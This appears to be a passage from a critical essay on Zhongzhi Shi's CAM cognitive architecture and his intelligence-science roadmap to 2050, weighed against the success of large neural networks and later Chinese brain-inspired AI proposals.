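Shi uses "consciousness" in two senses. When he introduces the consciousness module in *Mind Computation*, he calls consciousness a subjective experience, but he then assigns the module automatic control, motivation, metacognition and attention. The 2011 abstract describes consciousness as "a set of planning schemes" that arrange CAM's components for different tasks. A program could carry out these control functions whether or not it felt anything.

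Philosophers separate access consciousness, which is having information available to report, from phenomenal consciousness, which is what an experience feels like. Rosenbloom and colleagues point out that Baars's theory deals with access. A robot that could use the broadcast about the box to tell someone "there is a box in my way" would have something like access consciousness, though in Baars's theory information must be in the workspace to be conscious, and being there may not be enough. CAM omits this qualification and treats whatever wins the competition as the content of consciousness.

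Nothing in CAM's design relates directly to phenomenal consciousness. Shi reproduces a list, by Baars and the neuroscientist David Edelman, of seventeen features of conscious states. CAM has counterparts for some of them, such as limited capacity and usefulness for decisions, but no module corresponds to subjectivity. Other theories link experience to feedback within a brain area or to the physical structure of cause and effect in a system. CAM's modules could run on many kinds of hardware, so a supporter of those theories could not tell from the design whether a CAM robot would have experiences. Shi's own test for the consciousness criterion also concerns function, since it says a model should reproduce phenomena such as subliminal perception and implicit learning and explain what they are for.

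### How much of CAM could someone program?

Some parts of CAM are nearly ready for a programmer, while others are little more than a list of duties.

| Part | What Shi provides | What a programmer would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Formulas for changes in sensor readings | Very little |
| Facts and actions | A formal language with a reasoning procedure | The facts and actions themselves |
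| Novelty | A standard type of neural network | Training data and settings |
| Interest | The statement that it depends on novelty | The function and the threshold |
| Motivation | The format of a rule | A way to calculate its strength |
| Global workspace | Four qualities that a winner should have | A way to measure and weigh them |
| Metacognition | A list of tasks | A method |

Even the precise parts of CAM need correction. *Mind Computation* includes a 25-line algorithm for deciding whether a remembered episode matches a cue. It compares the first states, looks for a matching action and then calls itself on what remains. But the only line that returns "true" requires a shorter comparison to have returned "true" first, so the algorithm as printed can never find a match. A simple fix is to return "true" once the algorithm has matched everything in the cue.

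Connecting awareness to memory is a harder problem. CAM has no general method for converting the numbers that awareness produces, such as −220, into the logical statements that the memories contain, such as `blocked(corridor)`. Early versions of the agent used a rule written in advance. Shi and Huang (2019), in *Cognitive Model of Brain-Machine Integration*, replaced the rule with a neural network that sorted pictures of signposts into three signals: go on, turn left and turn right. That was enough to guide a simulated rat through a maze, but a robot in a real corridor would need to recognise far more than three things.

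## How far did the programme get towards general AI?

Shi's programme produced a design for a mind, a roadmap with target dates and tests of individual parts of the design, but apparently no working system that used all of it. Meanwhile, other developers built systems with several of the abilities on his roadmap by training large neural networks, without first building a model of the mind.

### The argument of the 2011 talk

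Shi put his case to the AGI research community at its 2011 conference. In the abstract of his talk, he defines general intelligence as the ability to solve "a variety of complex problems" in the real world. He argues that people have this ability and computers do not, and that the task of AGI research is to close the gap. He concludes that intelligence science, which studies how people solve such problems, points in the right direction.

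The abstract does not give enough support for the conclusion. The human mind proves that general intelligence is possible, and it is an obvious place to look for ideas. But a machine organised very differently might solve the same range of problems, and copying the mind might not be the quickest route even if it works.

World Scientific's *Mind Computation* comes closer to giving a reason, in a passage on brain-like chips. IBM's question-answering computer Watson ran on 90 servers and used 85,000 watts when it beat human contestants, whereas an adult brain uses about 20 watts. Shi thinks Watson and IBM's chess computer Deep Blue won by speed and storage rather than intelligence. That was a fair criticism of two machines that could do little outside their contests, but it did not show that every machine designed without regard to the brain would be just as narrow.

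### The World Wide Brain

The talk also presented a "World Wide Brain" as a concrete instance of CAM. Shi describes it as a future system in which people and the Internet would interact and share information. It would connect the human brain with online resources "much more intensively" than technologies not based on intelligence science. The abstract does not specify whether the connection would use a screen, electrodes or something else.

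It is hard to see how this is an instance of CAM, a design for a single mind with its own memories and goals. The Internet could perhaps serve as the long-term memory, but the abstract leaves open whose goals the system would pursue and what would receive the broadcasts from its global workspace. People would still supply the general intelligence, so the system would not close the gap between people and computers. Shi seems to have dropped the idea, or at least the name, since no chapter or section of *Mind Computation* has it as a title.

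### A roadmap to 2050

On 29 October 2013, Shi presented a roadmap for intelligence science at a forum of CAAI, China's AI association. The roadmap became the last part of *Mind Computation*.

| Stage | Target date | Goal | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary brain-like computing | 2020 | Machines listen, speak, read and write accurately | Largely reached, a few years late and by a different route |
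| Advanced brain-like computing | 2035 | Machines have high IQ and high emotional intelligence | Not yet due, and hard to test as stated |
| Super-brain computing | 2050 | A computer with human-level intelligence that is also fast, economical, fault-tolerant and conscious | Not yet due; partly reached in intelligence and speed |

For the first stage, Shi identified meaning as the main obstacle. Ordinary language is full of ambiguity, which people resolve using context and their knowledge of the world. He concluded that someone would have to collect that knowledge, organise it and put it in a form that computers could use efficiently. He expected this to be a very large job and wrote that a universal, high-quality language system needed "a long-term effort", which seems hard to reconcile with a target of 2020.

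He was right that resolving ambiguity takes a lot of knowledge, but developers found they did not have to organise most of it by hand, because a large neural network picks up much of it while learning to predict text. OpenAI's GPT-3 wrote fluent prose in 2020 but often lost the thread or got facts wrong. ChatGPT made it convenient to converse with a computer on almost any subject when it came out at the end of 2022.

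The book's example of progress in speech recognition is an early sign of this. A neural network with 6.6 million connections cut the lowest error rate on a standard set of telephone conversations by a third. GPT-3 had 175 billion adjustable connections, more than 26,000 times as many.

The second stage lacks a usable test. Shi gives the traditional formula for IQ:

`IQ = 100 × mental age / physical age`

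Calculating IQ by dividing mental age by actual age and multiplying by 100 makes little sense for software. A one-year-old program that answered questions like an average 16-year-old would have an IQ of 1,600. Shi's list for emotional intelligence includes telling love from liking, knowing that anger can turn into shame, controlling one's own moods and coping with frustration. Chatbots can already do the first two in text. The last two assume that the machine has moods to control, and Shi does not explain how to check whether it does.

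Shi is more specific about the hardware for 2050. He expects computers to become 100 million to a billion times faster within 40 years and to reach 10^24 operations per second. The fastest supercomputers passed 10^18 in 2022, so speeds would have to rise by an average of more than 60% a year from then until 2050. He also wanted graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick, to replace silicon, with graphene chips in large-scale production by 2025. That has not happened, and the processors that run today's AI are still made of silicon.

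The book's most promising evidence for low energy use is IBM's TrueNorth, a chip whose circuits imitate nerve cells. It has the equivalent of a million neurons and 256 million connections between them. It could pick out people, bicycles, cars, trucks and buses in a video while using 63 milliwatts. But IBM's engineers trained the network beforehand, off the chip, so that figure excludes the power used for training.

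There are no such measurements for the goal of consciousness. Shi wants the machine to be aware of itself and of its changing surroundings, and he calls for research on both conscious and unconscious processes, but he proposes no test for success. The book has no section on the risks and control of human-level AI. Its final paragraph only reports that the physicist Stephen Hawking feared the consequences of creating something that could match or surpass humans.

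### Recognising objects by binding their features

Shi's group turned one theory of the mind into a working program. The brain processes colour, shape and position in different areas, and psychologists want to know how it combines them into one object. Anne Treisman proposed that attention does this by selecting one location at a time and joining the features found there. Part of her evidence was that people who glimpse a red X and a blue O sometimes confidently report seeing a red O.

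Wang, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2012), in *A feature binding computational model for multi-class object categorization and recognition*, used this theory as the plan for a program that labels the objects in a picture. *Mind Computation* describes a method of the same design in detail:

1. The program divides the picture into a grid and gives each square a code for its texture. It does the same with larger squares and with the whole picture, so that every place has a local, a regional and a global description.
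2. From pictures that people have already labelled, it learns how strongly each pattern of codes suggests each label, and how strongly one label suggests another next to it.
3. A window, which stands for attention, moves across the picture. The program then chooses the set of labels that has the highest total score.

The probability of a set of labels is

`p = (1/Z) · exp(Σ λ_i f_i + Σ μ_j g_j)`

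Here `f_i` is 1 if a particular pattern occurs with a particular label and 0 if not, and `g_j` is 1 if a particular pair of labels are neighbours. The program learns the weights `λ_i` and `μ_j`, and `Z` makes the probabilities add up to 1. Of all the distributions that match the averages in the training pictures, this one has the highest entropy, so it adds as few assumptions as possible beyond those averages.

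An example with invented numbers shows how the method uses context. The program has to label a blue patch, and the texture adds 1.2 to the score for "sky" and 1.0 to the score for "sea". On texture alone, it would choose "sky". But if the next patch is a boat, that might add 0.1 for "sky" and 0.8 for "sea". The totals are then 1.3 and 1.8, so "sea" is about 1.6 times as probable as "sky" (exp 0.5), leaving aside the rest of the picture.

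Wang, Liu, Shi and colleagues tested their model on benchmark image collections, both for recognising objects and for giving one picture several labels. In their abstract, they call the results "competitive" with the best existing method but name no collection and give no accuracy figures. *Mind Computation* explains the method but reports no test results.

Even a good score would be weak evidence for the psychological theory. The formula is a conditional random field, a standard statistical method that other researchers introduced in 2001 for labelling sequences such as sentences. The program's "attention" also does much less than human attention, because the window passes over the whole picture, skipping only patches that closely resemble their neighbours. To find out whether the theory helped, the group would have needed to compare the program with a version that used the same statistical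 method but had no attention window.

The method also came at an unlucky time, because in 2012 a much larger neural network won the main international image recognition contest by a wide margin, and researchers soon gave up most methods that relied on hand-designed texture codes.

### Joining brains and computers

China's national programme for basic research funded part of the research in *Mind Computation* through a project called "Cognitive computing model for brain computer collaborative". Shi hoped to have live animals and computers carry out tasks together.

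The group's trials of CAM in this area, on generating goals in 2015 and reading signposts in 2019, used simulated rats. Both were reasonable tests of a component, but they provide little evidence about general intelligence, since a maze with three kinds of signpost offers very few choices. A live rat would make the task more realistic but the result harder to interpret, because some of the performance would come from the animal's own balance, senses and ability to learn rather than from the machine.

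These experiments covered object recognition, motivation and the reading of signs separately, and none ran CAM as a whole. The group may have published a fuller test elsewhere, perhaps in Chinese. In the book's preface, Shi describes research on mind computation as "at an initial stage".

A whole-system test was possible at the time. Chris Eliasmith's group in Canada had built Spaun, a simulated brain that could carry out eight unrelated tasks. Kotseruba and Tsotsos list its architecture among the few that could switch between tasks without being reset. Shi discusses Spaun at length in *Mind Computation* and considers it a new benchmark for the field, although he criticises it for being unable to learn new tasks. CAM's design includes functions that Spaun lacks, such as motivation and metacognition, but other people could observe Spaun's abilities.

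Shi's group was not unusual in this. Most of the architectures that Kotseruba and Tsotsos reviewed needed a separate model, new settings or a new store of knowledge for every task. They called the lack of adequate experiments by far the field's most pressing problem, and found complaints about it from researchers from the early 1990s to 2017.

### The argument against today's AI

The strongest evidence against Shi's position is the success of large neural networks. Developers build today's most general systems by training such networks on huge amounts of text, images and computer code, and then on tasks and human feedback. These systems can finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day, and they have proved theorems that mathematicians had left open. Their developers did not first have to design a motivation module or divide the systems' memory into semantic and episodic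 parts.

Kotseruba and Tsotsos left deep learning out of their survey on the grounds that its models worked only in limited domains and did not form a unified system, but that reason is much weaker now.

Some researchers reply that such systems only appear intelligent. Wang, Bao and colleagues (2024), in *Brain-inspired artificial intelligence research*, argue that AI exceeds certain human abilities "in a statistical sense" without truly having them, because it fits patterns in data rather than thinking as people do. Shi cannot easily use this reply, because his 2011 definition concerns the ability to solve problems by whatever method. He could point out that he specified real-world environments, while these models work mostly on computers. But that objection concerns how much of the gap remains, and the gap has become much smaller without help from a model like CAM.

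A more modest version of his claim, that studying the brain can give AI useful ideas, holds up better. Wang and colleagues trace one example. In 1962, after studying cells in the visual cortex of cats and monkeys, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel proposed that this part of the brain works in layers. Their work inspired Kunihiko Fukushima's layered neural network of 1980, and by 1998 Yann LeCun and colleagues had a convolutional network that could classify images reliably. The network that overtook the texture methods in 2012 was also convolutional, so brain research did help produce the technology that left Shi's group behind.

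However, AI researchers took a single idea about wiring from the brain here and left most of the rest to training. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that deep learning is becoming less and less like a nervous system. This history supports borrowing particular mechanisms from neuroscience, but gives little support to planning the whole mind in advance.

### What large models still lack

Other Chinese researchers continue to argue that AI should learn from human memory. In *Machine Memory Intelligence*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) criticise large models for using too much data and power, forgetting old knowledge when they learn something new, and being poor at logical reasoning.

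The last objection is out of date, because large models can now prove new theorems. The first is stronger. Zheng and colleagues estimate that training GPT-3 used about 1.29 million kilowatt-hours of electricity, some 370 times what a 20-watt brain uses in its first 20 years. The comparison slightly favours the brain, because developers can copy a trained model any number of times, whereas every person has to learn from the beginning.

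Forgetting is the objection closest to Shi's interests. Training normally adjusts connections throughout a network, so learning one task can damage what the network learned about another. According to Zheng and colleagues, changes in the brain are local, which protects older memories. Developers can work around the problem, for example by mixing old examples into the new training data or by leaving the network unchanged and giving it written notes to use. These methods help, but they don't produce a system that keeps learning from its own experience, as people do, and researchers are still working on continual learning.

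Zheng and colleagues' remedy places modules for representation, learning and reasoning around a central store of "machine memory". The reasoning module would solve a new kind of problem slowly and logically, then store the result so that it could answer quickly the next time. CAM has no equivalent mechanism. *Machine Memory Intelligence* is a perspective article that sets out a framework and a research agenda. As with CAM, the complete system has not been tested, so it is not yet known whether it would overcome the limits of large models.

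### Who took up Shi's work?

Shi has won awards in China. *Mind Computation* lists a National Science and Technology Progress Award in 2012, an achievement award in 2013 from CAAI, where he had been a vice chair, and a prize in 2016 for his work on multi-agent systems. The book does not connect any of these awards with CAM. Shi also thanks several leading foreign researchers for discussions, including John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom, who worked on Soar.

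There is much less sign that others built on CAM. The reference list of Kotseruba and Tsotsos has no entry under Shi's name, so CAM is almost certainly not among the 84 architectures they examined. Its absence is not necessarily a judgement on its quality, because they started from existing surveys and online catalogues, which may have missed work from China. They also generally required a working implementation and at least one practical application beyond a simple illustration, which CAM would have had trouble providing, judging by the simulated rats.

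The recent Chinese papers do not cite Shi either. Wang and colleagues list "intelligence science" as a keyword and call for the same partnership between AI and the study of the brain, but none of their 104 references is to Shi. They almost certainly knew of him, because one of them, Huang Tiejun, edited the proceedings of the 2018 intelligence science conference with him. Zheng and colleagues do not cite Shi in any of their 99 references. Like CAM, their proposal moves knowledge from long-term memory into working memory for reasoning, but psychologists had described that arrangement long before either group adopted it.
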